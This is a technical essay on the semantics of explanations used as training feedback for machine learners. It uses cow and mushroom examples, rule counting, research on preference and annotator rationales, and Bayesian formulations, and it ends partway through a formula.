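# The semantics of explanations used as training feedback

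## Why examples leave the rule open, and what an explanation can add

In supervised learning, a system learns a task from inputs already paired with the right outputs. For example, a person labels each photograph "cow" or "no cow", and a training program adjusts the system until its answers agree with the labels. The system being trained is the learner, and the person or system that supplies the feedback is the teacher. A label gives an answer without the reason for it, but the teacher usually knows the reason too and can add an explanation, such as "that's a cow, and the meadow has nothing to do with it". An explanation, in this sense, is a statement or annotation supplied for training that says why an answer or behaviour is right, wrong or wanted. However, reasons in ordinary language are ambiguous, and a learner can use one only with a rule for what it implies about the task.

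### Many rules fit the same examples

Training gives the learner a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Each rule it could adopt is a hypothesis, and the set of all these hypotheses is its hypothesis class. In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) described learning from examples as a search through a vast space of possible definitions. They saw the central problem as finding data, assumptions and knowledge that narrow the search.

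Suppose the learner can detect only two things in a photograph, a cow-shaped animal and grass. There are then four kinds of photograph, and a rule has to answer "cow" or "no cow" for each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The teacher shows a cow in a meadow, labelled "cow", and an empty beach, labelled "no cow". Twelve of the sixteen rules get at least one of these wrong. The other four fit both labels perfectly, and no two of them agree on all new photographs:

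| Answer "cow" when the photograph has | A cow on a beach | An empty meadow |
|---|---|---|
| a cow-shaped animal | cow | no cow |
| grass | no cow | cow |
| both | no cow | no cow |
| either | cow | cow |

A thousand more cows in meadows and a thousand more empty beaches would leave all four standing. Now the teacher adds that the grass has nothing to do with it. If the learner takes this to mean that adding or removing grass never changes the answer, only the first rule survives. One sentence has replaced two labels, for photographs that the teacher may not have. (Had the teacher said "it's a cow because of the animal", a second rule would have survived too, and which one depends on the reading of "because".)

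The number of labels an explanation can save grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of input and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Each label on a new kind of input halves the number of rules that remain, so a learner open to every rule needs all 1,024 labels. A teacher who says that only the first feature matters reduces the possibilities to four rules: always yes, always no, the same as the feature, or its opposite. Two labels, one for each value of that feature, then identify the rule. This is an extreme case, since every practical learner is designed in a way that favours some rules over others, a preference researchers call inductive bias. A false explanation also narrows the possibilities just as quickly as a true one. If the second feature matters as well, the teacher's explanation has excluded the correct rule, and no later label can restore it.

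Neural networks can learn a rule that fits the training examples but isn't the intended one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of this, including image classifiers that recognise cows in pasture but miss them on a beach. In the paper's own small demonstration, the training images showed stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these images correctly: one uses shape, another location, and a third the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People go by shape, but a plain three-layer network learned location, and its performance fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the objects.

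Location here is a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in training but not where the system will be used. Out-of-distribution generalisation is how a trained system behaves on kinds of input that its training data did not contain. The usual test, on held-back examples from the same source, cannot detect the problem because the shortcut works there too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and its predictions relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

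The teacher can often just collect better examples. A photographer who knows that the training photos all show grass can take more at the beach. Tao and Shokri (2025) favour training on reasons, but they grant in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that where people know of a misleading correlation, removing it from the data is simpler and works better than penalising the learner for using it. Adding more examples is not a cure in itself, since large datasets have regularities of their own, and for a rare disease or a defect in a new product there may be few examples to add. An explanation should be worth the effort in these cases.

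Tao and Shokri tested this on drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. For each drawing they supplied a small square that marked the tip of the triangle or the arc of the circle. They trained 30 networks in each condition and then tested them on bare triangles and circles, where only the intended rule helps. With 50 training drawings, networks trained on labels alone averaged 58.7% correct, little better than guessing, and networks that also used the marks averaged 77.2%. With 1,000 drawings the figures were 84.6% and 91.6%, but the gain disappeared when those drawings contained nine of one animal for every one of the other. The drawings are artificial, and the researchers chose marks that they knew were enough to determine the answer. Their comparison with an older way of training on marked regions is more telling. The older method reached only 61.6% with 50 drawings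 and 82.2% with 1,000, so it matters a good deal how the training procedure uses a mark to change the learner.

### Labels and preferences need an assumed meaning too

A learner cannot use feedback without an assumption about what it means. This is true of labels and thumbs-ups as well as explanations, even though a label or a thumbs-up can seem like plain data and less vague than an explanation.

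In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple codes of conduct, such as a school meal policy and a rule about which dogs may live in an apartment building. Each code prohibited three features. One group of labellers saw a picture and answered whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any was. Another group read the code and answered directly whether the picture violated it. The two procedures are logically the same, but the first produced more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points on average for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and online comments. Telling the first group what the judgement was about did not remove the difference. Models trained on the first group's labels found more violations than people did. The labellers and the people who would have used the model understood "violation" in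 the training data differently.

Praise and blame leave the rule even more open than examples do. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on certain cells. The experimenters scripted the dog so that in the last of three rounds it always took the same safe but roundabout path, and they recorded the feedback on its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50. Trainers whose dog had earlier walked straight through the forbidden cells gave that step an average of +9.8. Trainers whose dog had taken the roundabout path all along gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had earlier found the best path gave it −10.8. A learner that reads praise as "this is the right action" would draw the wrong lesson from the first group, who apparently meant "this is better than before".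 Silence can also mean different things. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment that changed what trainers' silence meant by telling them that the agent would take it as approval, or as disapproval.

Comparisons between two pieces of behaviour, a common form of feedback for language models and robots, have the same gap. The learner's task is to infer a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, from the teacher's choices. The standard method looks for the reward function under which those choices were most probable. As Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out, this is under-specified until someone supplies the formula for the probability. Most work assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues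 propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the clip that departs less from the best available decisions. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, the two assumptions are:

- summed reward: P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B)
- regret: P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape, and no driver could have done better. In clip B, the car starts out safe and ends up speeding at the wall, but the clip stops before the impact. For illustration, let the scrape have a reward of −1 and the coming crash a reward of −5. If preferences depend on summed reward, A scores −1 and B scores 0, so a person prefers A with probability σ(−1), about 0.27. If preferences depend on regret, A scores 0 and B scores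 5, so the probability is σ(5), about 0.99. A teacher who picks A therefore gives evidence against this reward function under the first assumption and for it under the second. Knox and colleagues also collected real preferences in a grid-world task, and the regret formula predicted them better than the summed-reward formula did.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put the general point into one formula. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. A grounding function ψ translates each option into a course of behaviour, since a reward function can score behaviour but cannot score a word or the press of a button. The probability of the choice is then

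$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

where r is the reward function and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Suppose someone switches a robot off. The options are pressing the button and leaving it alone; the first translates into standing still from that moment, the second into whatever the robot was about to do. The learner concludes that standing still probably had the higher reward. If the person was merely closing up for the night, the set of options was wrong and so is the conclusion. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for options that nobody has written down. Their scheme remains in use, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

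For explanations, the corresponding assumption is a semantics, a rule that determines how an explanation, in its context, excludes hypotheses or changes their probabilities. In the cow example, the semantics was "adding or removing grass never changes the answer", and it excluded three rules out of four. The interpreter is whatever applies the semantics in practice, such as a loss function (the quantity that training reduces), a parser that translates sentences into logic, or a language model. Often the designer has never stated the semantics, and it exists only in the interpreter's behaviour. This was the case in Tao and Shokri's comparison, where two training procedures benefited differently from marked regions. Explanations need a semantics just as labels do, but a sentence can bear on the hypotheses in many more ways than a yes or a no.

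### Three uses of explanations in training

Teachers supply explanations at different points, and this affects what the explanation has to cover.

A teacher may comment on the learner's own output, for example by pointing out a mistake in how the learner sorted an email or summarised a text. Because the comment is about what this learner did on this occasion, its meaning can shift with the learner's earlier behaviour, as the meaning of the praise for the virtual dog did.

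A teacher can also attach a reason to a training example, regardless of how the learner currently handles that example. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) gives a case from a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another. In the first sentence, a blond child is kneeling on a couch; in the second, the child has brown hair. The pair is labelled "contradiction". One form of explanation is a highlight, or rationale, which marks the parts of an input that matter for its label, in this case the words "blond" and "brown". The other is a free-text sentence, such as one saying that a blond child would not have brown hair. Hartmann and Sonntag note that a highlight cannot convey knowledge beyond the importance of the marked words. The written explanation adds that the two hair colours exclude each other, which a learner could apply to other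 children.

The third use does not tie the reasons to any single example. A developer might train a language model on a document that says an assistant should not guess the dose of a medicine, because a person who trusts the guess may be harmed. The model then has to apply that reason mostly in situations the writer did not list.

A large field is devoted to producing explanations that systems give their users. These explanations are output rather than feedback, and the system learns nothing from them unless a teacher corrects them. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorts email into work and personal and shows the user which words were behind each decision and how much weight each had. The user can correct this explanation by raising the weight of a word the program ignored or lowering the weight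 of one that led it to a wrong decision, and these corrections are feedback. With labels alone, the user could report that a colleague's message about baseball was personal, but could not tell the program which words to rely on next time.

### From proofs to language models

The word "explanation" entered machine learning in the 1980s with the explanation-based learning of Mitchell and colleagues, and of DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*. The learner built the explanation itself, as a proof from background rules that a single example belonged to a concept. Feedback that gave reasons for individual labels came later. Hartmann and Sonntag trace it in language processing to 2004, and Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed a form that has lasted, in which annotators mark the phrases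 that justify a label. One of the three marked up 1,800 film reviews, and at the largest training size the accuracy of a classifier that sorted reviews into favourable and unfavourable rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking roughly doubled the annotation time for most annotators, so a fair comparison would use about twice as many plain labels. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treated the marks as evidence about the rule the annotator had in mind, by modelling how someone who knows the rule would choose what to mark.

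In 2019, Teso and Kersting introduced the name "explanatory interactive learning" for combining this kind of feedback with the explanations that systems produce. Their method, CAIPI, shows the user which inputs drove a prediction and turns the user's corrections into further training data. EluciDebug was a forerunner. Free-form sentences were harder to use. The dominant method in Hartmann and Sonntag's survey used a parser to translate each sentence into a small test, which the system then ran on unlabelled texts to produce more, if noisier, labels. Language models can now do without the parser, taking the explanation as ordinary text in a prompt or in training data. The explanation's effect then depends on how earlier training shaped the model's response to such text, and there is no written rule that a teacher could consult.

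## What a sentence with "because" leaves open

Suppose a teacher shows the learner a fly agaric, a red-capped mushroom with white gills and a ring around its stem, and says "this mushroom is poisonous because it has white gills". The label "poisonous" gives the answer for this mushroom, but the reason could mean several things, and how the learner treats the next mushroom depends on which meaning it assumes.

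### Seven ambiguities

| Left open | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| The relation claimed | White gills are a sign of poison | White gills make the mushroom poisonous |
| The contrast case | This mushroom would be safe with other gills | The safe mushroom next to it has other gills |
| The scope | The gills decide it for this mushroom | The gills decide it for every mushroom |
| The strength | White gills always mean poison | White gills usually mean poison |
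| What the feature word refers to | Only pure white | Any pale colour |
| Features the teacher did not mention | The ring and the cap are irrelevant | The ring and the cap may matter too |
| What the teacher is explaining | Why the mushroom is poisonous | Why the teacher thinks so |

A toxin makes the mushroom poisonous, and white gills are at best a sign of it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, count "E because C" as true only if C is one of the actual causes of E. They discuss a standard example, a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Hearing about the pills might make this less surprising to somebody who knew very little about men, but the pills don't explain it. By their criterion, the mushroom teacher has said something false. But a learner that ignored the sentence would lose a useful clue, so in training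 "because" often has to cover evidence as well as causes.

Rephrasing the reason as "if the gills are white, it's poisonous" doesn't help. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) models a listener who considers why the speaker chose such a sentence. With no further context, this listener cannot tell whether the "if" clause describes the cause or the effect. The difference matters to a learner once conditions change. Dyeing the gills brown removes the sign but not the poison. In a region where most white-gilled mushrooms are edible, white gills are no longer a useful warning, but the toxin is just as dangerous.

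A learner that works from photographs also has to connect the words "white gills" to something in the pixels. Circling the gills is no clearer, because the circle could refer to their colour, their spacing, or their presence (some mushrooms have pores instead).

The last row of the table matters most when the teacher is wrong. If the mushroom is harmless, "because it has white gills" cannot explain why it is poisonous, but may still accurately describe how the teacher came to think so. A learner can use the explanation to predict this teacher's judgements but should not use it to decide which mushrooms are safe to eat.

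### How many rules each reading leaves

The scope and the treatment of unmentioned features affect how many rules remain possible. Three yes-or-no features give 2³ = 8 kinds of mushroom and, by the same count as for the cow photographs, 2⁸ = 256 rules. Let f(g, r, c) be a rule's answer, 1 for poisonous and 0 for safe, where g, r and c equal 1 if the mushroom has white gills, a ring and a red cap. The label gives f(1, 1, 1) = 1, and 128 rules agree with it. If all rules are equally probable beforehand, each halving of their number gives one bit of information. The label therefore gives one bit, and a reading that leaves N of the 128 rules adds log₂(128/N) more.

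| Reading of the explanation | What it requires | Rules left | Bits added to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (label alone) | f(1, 1, 1) = 1 | 128 | 0 |
| Gills matter somewhere | f(1, r, c) ≠ f(0, r, c) for some r and c | 120 | 0.09 |
| But-for necessity | f(0, 1, 1) = 0 | 64 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | f(1, r, c) = 1 for every r and c | 16 | 3 |
| But-for necessity and sufficiency | both of these conditions | 8 | 4 |
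| Nothing but gills can matter | f(g, r, c) is the same for every r and c | 2 | 6 |

The weakest reading is that the gills make a difference for at least one mushroom. This excludes only the rules that ignore gills. Such a rule gives one answer for each of the four combinations of ring and cap, and the label has already fixed one of those answers, so there are 2³ = 8 of these rules and 120 remain. In 19 of the 120, white gills matter only by making some mushrooms safe, which is unlikely to be what the teacher meant.

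Read as but-for necessity, the explanation means that this mushroom would not be poisonous without its white gills. That fixes the answer for one more kind of mushroom, with a ring and a red cap but different gills, and leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules. Read as sufficiency, it means that every mushroom with white gills is poisonous. That fixes the answers for the four kinds with white gills and leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules for the other four. The two readings together fix five answers and leave 2³ = 8 rules. If only the gills can matter, the remaining rules are "everything is poisonous" and "poisonous exactly when the gills are white". The first ignores the gills, so a learner that also assumes the gills matter is left with only the second.

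Neither but-for necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Suppose the correct rule is that mushrooms with white gills or a red cap are poisonous. White gills are then sufficient, but this mushroom would still be poisonous without them because its cap is red. If the rule instead requires both, white gills are necessary for this mushroom to be poisonous but not sufficient, because a white-gilled mushroom with a brown cap is safe.

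Philosophers call the first situation overdetermination. Harding and colleagues give the example of a woman who has been to both sunny Rome and a tanning salon. Either alone would have tanned her, so neither passes the but-for test. Theories of causation usually handle such cases by testing one cause while imagining the other absent. A learner that applies the plain but-for test to every "because" would exclude the correct rule whenever a case has two good reasons for its label.

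White gills are not sufficient to make a mushroom poisonous, since the oyster mushroom has them and is edible. The but-for reading fits real mushrooms better. Caesar's mushroom has a ring and a reddish-orange cap, but its gills are yellow, and it is edible. A learner that assumed sufficiency would have gained more bits from the teacher's sentence, but it would have excluded the correct rule.

A weaker version of sufficiency would keep it. If "usually" means that at least three of the four white-gilled kinds are poisonous, at most one of the three unlabelled ones can be safe. There are then four ways to label those three and 16 ways to label the kinds without white gills, so 64 rules remain and the explanation adds one bit instead of three.

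Changing the contrast case can also alter what the learner believes without changing the number of rules left. Suppose the teacher was comparing the fly agaric with a safe mushroom on the table that has a red cap but neither white gills nor a ring. The safe label for that mushroom also leaves 64 rules, but only 32 of them are among the 64 that pass the but-for test, because the ring could now account for the whole difference.

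These gaps widen quickly as features are added. With n features, but-for necessity still fixes one answer and adds one bit, whereas sufficiency adds 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 bits, which is 511 bits for ten features. A photograph has far more than ten features, so the designer's choice between the two readings almost entirely determines how much the learner will take from an explanation.

### Which question the teacher was answering

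The words of a sentence with "because" can allow several readings, and the question the sentence answers often settles which one is meant. Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that people explain something by answering a question that begins with "why", so anyone who wants a theory of explanation first has to work out what such questions ask. In his formal model, a question has three parts: a topic (the mushroom is poisonous), a contrast class made up of the topic and its alternatives, and a relevance relation that determines what counts as a reason. In the mushroom table, the contrast case corresponds to the contrast class, and the relation claimed corresponds to the relevance relation.

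A common example is the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which asks why Adam ate it and not somebody else if the stress is on "Adam", and why he ate that and not some other food if the stress is on "apple". "Because he was hungry" explains why he ate the apple instead of leaving it on the tree, but not why he chose an apple over a pear. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* describes explaining, very roughly, as showing what picked out the actual fact from the alternatives that did not come true.

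*The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) defends the older view that a why-question is about the proposition after the "why", and argues that the two approaches, properly understood, should give equivalent readings. With two labels, the dispute makes little difference to the outcome being explained, since "why poisonous?" and "why poisonous rather than safe?" are the same question. Neither wording specifies which other mushroom the teacher was thinking of. With more labels, the outcome is also ambiguous. White gills may be a reason to call a mushroom poisonous rather than edible, but no reason to call it deadly rather than mildly toxic.

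Kitcher and Salmon made a different objection, that van Fraassen has no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation. This would be a serious fault in a semantics for training. If any relation can make something a reason, "because it has white gills" is compatible with every rule that fits the label, so the explanation adds no information beyond the label.

How much an explanation tells a listener also depends on what the listener already knows. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says she was just in Rome. He can work out that it was sunny there and that she spent time outdoors. If he already knew that it had rained in Rome all week, or that Alice had been there, the same answer would leave him as puzzled as before. Alice knows who she is talking to and can adjust her answer, but an annotator who writes reasons for a dataset usually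 can't, because the learner may not exist yet.

### What people infer from each other's explanations

People seem to expect a reason to hold beyond the case at hand. Lombrozo and Carey called this idea "Explanation for Export", meaning that explanations serve partly to give the listener something to use elsewhere. Vasil (2022), with Ruggeri and Lombrozo, took up the idea in studying how children use explanations to generalise. Giving an explanation can also affect the person explaining. Brockbank (2022) summarises earlier experiments in which asking learners to explain led them towards the hypotheses with the broadest scope. Annotators asked for a reason may therefore lean towards general rules, even where a remark about the one case would be safer, though these experiments tested learners, not annotators.

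People also select which causes to mention, usually one or two of the many that contribute to an outcome. They find some true explanations much better than others, or "lovelier", in the philosopher Peter Lipton's word. If a speaker's choice follows a pattern that the listener knows, it carries information beyond the literal meaning.

In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg tested whether listeners pick this up. In one of their scenarios, two balls head for a third, and each must get past a barrier that lets it through either 80% or 20% of the time. Depending on the condition, either both balls must hit the third to send it through a gate, or one is enough. Both balls get past their barriers, and the participant chooses which one to cite as the reason the third went through the gate. A second scenario replaced the ball that was unlikely to get through with an employee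 who came to the office against instructions and helped set off a motion detector.

The first experiment had 154 participants, and each saw only one of the two conditions. Of the 76 for whom both events were needed, 89% cited the unusual one, compared with only 32% of the 78 for whom either was enough. The participants then learned which ball or employee another person had cited, and rated whether that event had been the unusual one on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly). Their ratings averaged 84.6 if both events had been needed and 41.4 if either was enough.

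A second experiment, with 143 participants, reversed the task. They knew which event was unusual and had to work out whether both events had been needed. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that both were, they averaged 74.1 when the explanation cited the unusual event and 27.3 when it cited the ordinary one. The first average is close to what Bayes' rule gives. In this experiment people cited the unusual event 87% of the time if both were needed and 33% if either was enough, so with even prior odds, an explanation citing the unusual event makes the probability that both were needed 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725.

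Suppose white gills are rare where the teacher lives and rings are common. On this pattern, "because it has white gills" suggests that a mushroom needs both white gills and a ring to be poisonous. A learner that assumed the ring was irrelevant because the teacher didn't mention it would then be wrong. But the inference depends on the speaker. Of the 143 participants, 44 cited the unusual event in both situations, so their choice doesn't indicate whether both events were needed. The experiments were also about causes, with only two possible explanations and two possible situations.

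Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, used a harder task close to the mushroom example. Their 298 participants drew balls from four urns, A to D, in which the chance of a coloured ball was 90%, 60%, 40% and 10%. Under a hidden rule, a draw won if it included coloured balls from both A and D, or one from C. Each participant saw ten draws, only four of them distinct, and then predicted the outcome of all sixteen possible draws. One group saw only the outcomes. A second group also read, for each draw, the reason that two models of human judgement ranked highest. A third group read reasons drawn from the remaining true causes.

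The group shown only outcomes got 11.93 of the sixteen right on average. The group given reasons of the kind people would choose averaged 12.76, and the group given other true reasons averaged 11.01. So a true explanation can leave a learner worse off than no explanation, apparently because the learner expects the teacher to have picked the most important cause. Most people given the helpful reasons still did not work out the whole rule. A very common conclusion among them was that only urn C mattered, which is right for fourteen of the sixteen draws.

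Teachers also sometimes have to guess. In an experiment with 284 people, *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) found that participants explaining an outcome both inferred the state of things they had not observed and selected among the causes. A cause that a teacher cites may therefore be a guess, and the learner cannot tell this from the word "because".

### What annotators provide

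Researchers who collect explanations for language tasks often treat them as one kind of data. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, divides them into three types, adapting a classification from Lombrozo. In his main example, the learner decides whether a text supports the claim that Puff Daddy's album *No Way Out* came out in 1997.

- A proximal mechanism gives some of the steps from the text to the label: "it" in the second sentence refers to the album, and the date in that sentence is the date of its release.
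- Evidence is the part of the text that bears on the label, in this case the two sentences about the album. Highlights belong here. Tan argues that evidence alone does not explain, because it gives no information about how it leads to the label.
- A procedure is a rule that one can follow directly. For a different task, deciding whether a text describes two people as married, his example is that the words "and his wife" stand between their names.

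For the mushroom, the corresponding explanations would be an account of which species have white gills and which toxins they contain, a circle around the gills, and the instruction to call anything with white gills poisonous. The account shows how gills and poison are related, but the learner still has to turn it into a rule. The circle leaves nearly everything in the first table open. The instruction settles the scope and the strength, but it is wrong about oyster mushrooms.

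The question put to annotators also matters. "Why does this text have this label?" is too open-ended to produce useful answers, so researchers ask something more specific. Zaidan and colleagues asked their annotators to mark the most important words and phrases that would tell someone whether to see the film. Another project on reviews asked for all words that reflected the sentiment. An unmarked word is probably irrelevant under the second instruction but may just be less important under the first. Sen, Samory and colleagues, in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, found no standard wording. Some projects ask for everything that justifies the label, and others only for enough to justify it. They give the example "women are terrible drivers", which is sexist because of the words "women" and "terrible drivers" together. An annotator might mark only "terrible", and a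 learner that took that mark as sufficient would then label a sentence about terrible weather as sexist.

Better instructions will not solve every problem, because people have limits as explainers. Tan describes three, drawing on psychology. First, people can predict things they can't explain. Most drivers know that the car will start when they turn the key, but few could say in detail why. Second, people are unreliable about their own reasoning. In admissions decisions, for example, they can use legitimate information to justify a preference that rests on race. Third, everyday explanations are always incomplete, because nobody lists every assumption.

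Tan's examples from E-SNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, show how little information some written explanations contain. In one pair, the premise is that several bikers are on a stone road with spectators watching, and the conclusion is that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator chose the right label but explained it by saying that the spectators imply a bike competition, which is irrelevant to whether the bikers are on a stone road. Tan grants that incomplete explanations can still be very useful. But people can also write explanations for wrong labels, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the annotator understood the case.

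### Measuring whether highlights are sufficient or complete

Highlights are the easiest type to test, because a program can delete words and see what happens. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, did this for human highlights from six datasets. They trained a model on full texts and recorded its confidence in its own answer in three conditions: with the whole text, with only the marked words, and with only the unmarked words. Writing p for that confidence, they calculated two scores between 0 and 1:

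- sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(whole text) − p(marked words))
- comprehensiveness = max(0, p(whole text) − p(unmarked words))

If the model is 90% confident given the whole text, 70% given the marked words and 40% given the rest, the highlight scores 0.8 for sufficiency and 0.5 for comprehensiveness. Sufficiency in this technical sense is much weaker than the claim that every case with the feature gets the same answer, because it concerns a single text with everything but the marked words deleted. Comprehensiveness is a but-for test that compares the full text with the same text without the marked words.

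Human highlights did not reliably score well on either comprehensiveness or sufficiency. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four types of model tested, comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. Sufficiency was 0.77 on E-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions. In five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models, so the scores depend on the model as well as the highlight.

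Some highlights scored low because the annotators left out relevant words. For the claim about *No Way Out*, one annotator marked the sentence with the release date but not the album's title, and the highlight scored 0.005 for sufficiency. In a Wikipedia comment that contained two insults, the annotator marked only one. That highlight scored a perfect 1.0 for sufficiency but 0.001 for comprehensiveness, because the other insult remained after the marked words were removed. The case is overdetermined, like the tan, and a learner that interpreted the mark as but-for necessity would conclude that the marked insult hadn't mattered.

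Other low scores resulted from the model's limitations. An annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying" to show that two sentences contradicted each other. Any reader would accept this explanation, but the model had not learned that the words exclude each other, and the highlight scored 0.002 for sufficiency. Hartmann and Sonntag point out that, in general, such measures cannot fully separate what an explanation contains from how easily a model can use it.

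For some labels, the text contains no words to mark. Annotators of the Wikipedia comments had to mark personal attacks, so they marked on average less than 5% of the text in harmless comments, against 35% in attacks. Yet the nearly empty highlights scored better for sufficiency than the highlights in attacks, because the model predicted "no attack" even when it received no text. After Carton and colleagues corrected the scores for the model's prediction on an empty text, the highlights in harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text.

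A model's confidence sometimes did not match its accuracy. In four of the six datasets, a model tested on only the marked words got more answers right than one trained and tested on whole texts. In some cases, the first model had also been trained on only the marked words. Accuracy rose on MultiRC but fell on a set of short film-review snippets with almost the same sufficiency score, where a program had derived the highlights from people's ratings of individual phrases. A low sufficiency score is therefore a poor reason to discard a set of highlights.

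Carton and colleagues also removed marked words at random, a few at a time, to see how they worked together. In the film reviews and the Wikipedia comments, the scores suggested a lot of redundancy, with several marked words each pointing to the label. In E-SNLI and MultiRC, the marked words depended on each other, as "blond" and "brown" do in the contradiction about the child's hair. A learner could reasonably treat each marked phrase in a film review as a separate sign of the label. If it did the same in E-SNLI, it would wrongly learn that "brown" is a sign of contradiction.

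## Giving an explanation a formal meaning

When we counted the mushroom rules that survive "because it has white gills", we treated the explanation as a constraint and eliminated every rule that didn't satisfy the reading. A semantics can also be a likelihood, which is the probability that the teacher would give this explanation if a certain rule were correct. A likelihood can allow for teachers who make mistakes and teachers who choose what to mention.

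### Constraints and likelihoods

Harding and colleagues require "because" to cite an actual cause, so a listener who takes the sentence literally can rule out every situation in which the cited fact wasn't a cause. In their example, Alice explains her tan by saying "because I was in Rome". Suppose Bob knows that a tanning salon would have tanned her, and that Rome would have too, but only if it was sunny there. Since she is tanned, five combinations of Rome, sun and salon remain possible, and being in Rome helped to cause the tan in only two of them. If all five were equally probable, Alice's explanation would raise the probability of sun in Rome from 3/5 to 1 and lower the probability of a visit to the salon from 4/5 to 1/2, although she didn't mention the salon.

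A likelihood enters through Bayes' rule. Let h be a hypothesis, x the input, y its label and e the explanation. Then

$$P(h \mid x, y, e) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h)\,P(e \mid h, x, y)$$

The first factor is the prior probability of the hypothesis, the second measures how well the hypothesis fits the label, and the third is the semantics of the explanation.

A constraint is the special case of a teacher who makes no errors. Suppose P(e | h, x, y) is proportional to 1 − ε for every rule that satisfies the reading and to ε for every other rule, so that a larger ε means a less reliable teacher. The label on the fly agaric left 128 rules, and 16 of them made white gills sufficient for poison. The probability that one of those 16 is correct is then

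$$\frac{16(1-\varepsilon)}{16(1-\varepsilon) + 112\,\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.5 this is 0.125, the same as without the explanation. It rises to 0.56 at ε = 0.1, 0.93 at ε = 0.01, and exactly 1 at ε = 0, which is the constraint.

Even a small ε makes a large difference when the teacher is wrong. Suppose the learner next sees an oyster mushroom with white gills, no ring and no red cap, labelled safe. All 16 rules misclassify it. A learner that used the constraint has no hypothesis left, whereas a learner with ε = 0.01 still has the 64 rules that fit both labels, all equally probable, as if the teacher had given no explanation.

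A constraint also makes a less obvious assumption, that the teacher is equally likely to give this explanation under every rule that satisfies it. In Jeon and colleagues' formula for feedback as a choice, only the options with the highest reward keep any probability as β, the teacher's reliability, grows without limit. The learner can then replace the formula with the constraint that no other option has a higher reward than the chosen one. But if two options tie for best, the formula gives each a probability of one half instead of one, and the constraint ignores this difference.

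### Explanations as targets, inputs and priors

Neural networks have far too many possible rules to list, so training adjusts a set of numerical parameters, θ, instead. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, classify uses of explanations by where they enter this process. They start from the usual formula

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

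in which X stands for the inputs, Y for the targets that the network learns to produce, and p(θ) for the prior, the probability of the parameters before training on the labels. An explanation can serve as any of the three.

If explanations are targets, the network learns to write the reason as well as the label. This approach assumes that learning to write reasons will change the parameters that produce the labels. None of the studies of written explanations that Hase and Bansal reviewed found that the approach improved task performance. They call it surprising and possibly concerning that a model can learn to generate coherent explanations without any effect on its task performance.

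If explanations are inputs, the network reads them along with the case. Somebody or something then has to supply an explanation for each new case, before anyone knows the label. Written explanations also tend to reveal the label, so an apparent improvement may only be a person's answer passed on to the network. Developers can avoid asking a person each time. They can give the network the same set of explanations for every case, which works for up to a hundred or so, or have it retrieve old explanations that seem relevant, or train it to generate its own. Hase and Bansal represent the missing explanation as an unobserved variable Z and average over its possible values:

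$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto \int p(Y \mid Z, X, \theta)\,p(Z \mid X)\,p(\theta)\,dZ$$

If explanations determine the prior, they change which parameters the learner favours before it considers the labels. Hase and Bansal write this as

$$p(\theta \mid \{e\}) = \mathcal{I}(\{e\})$$

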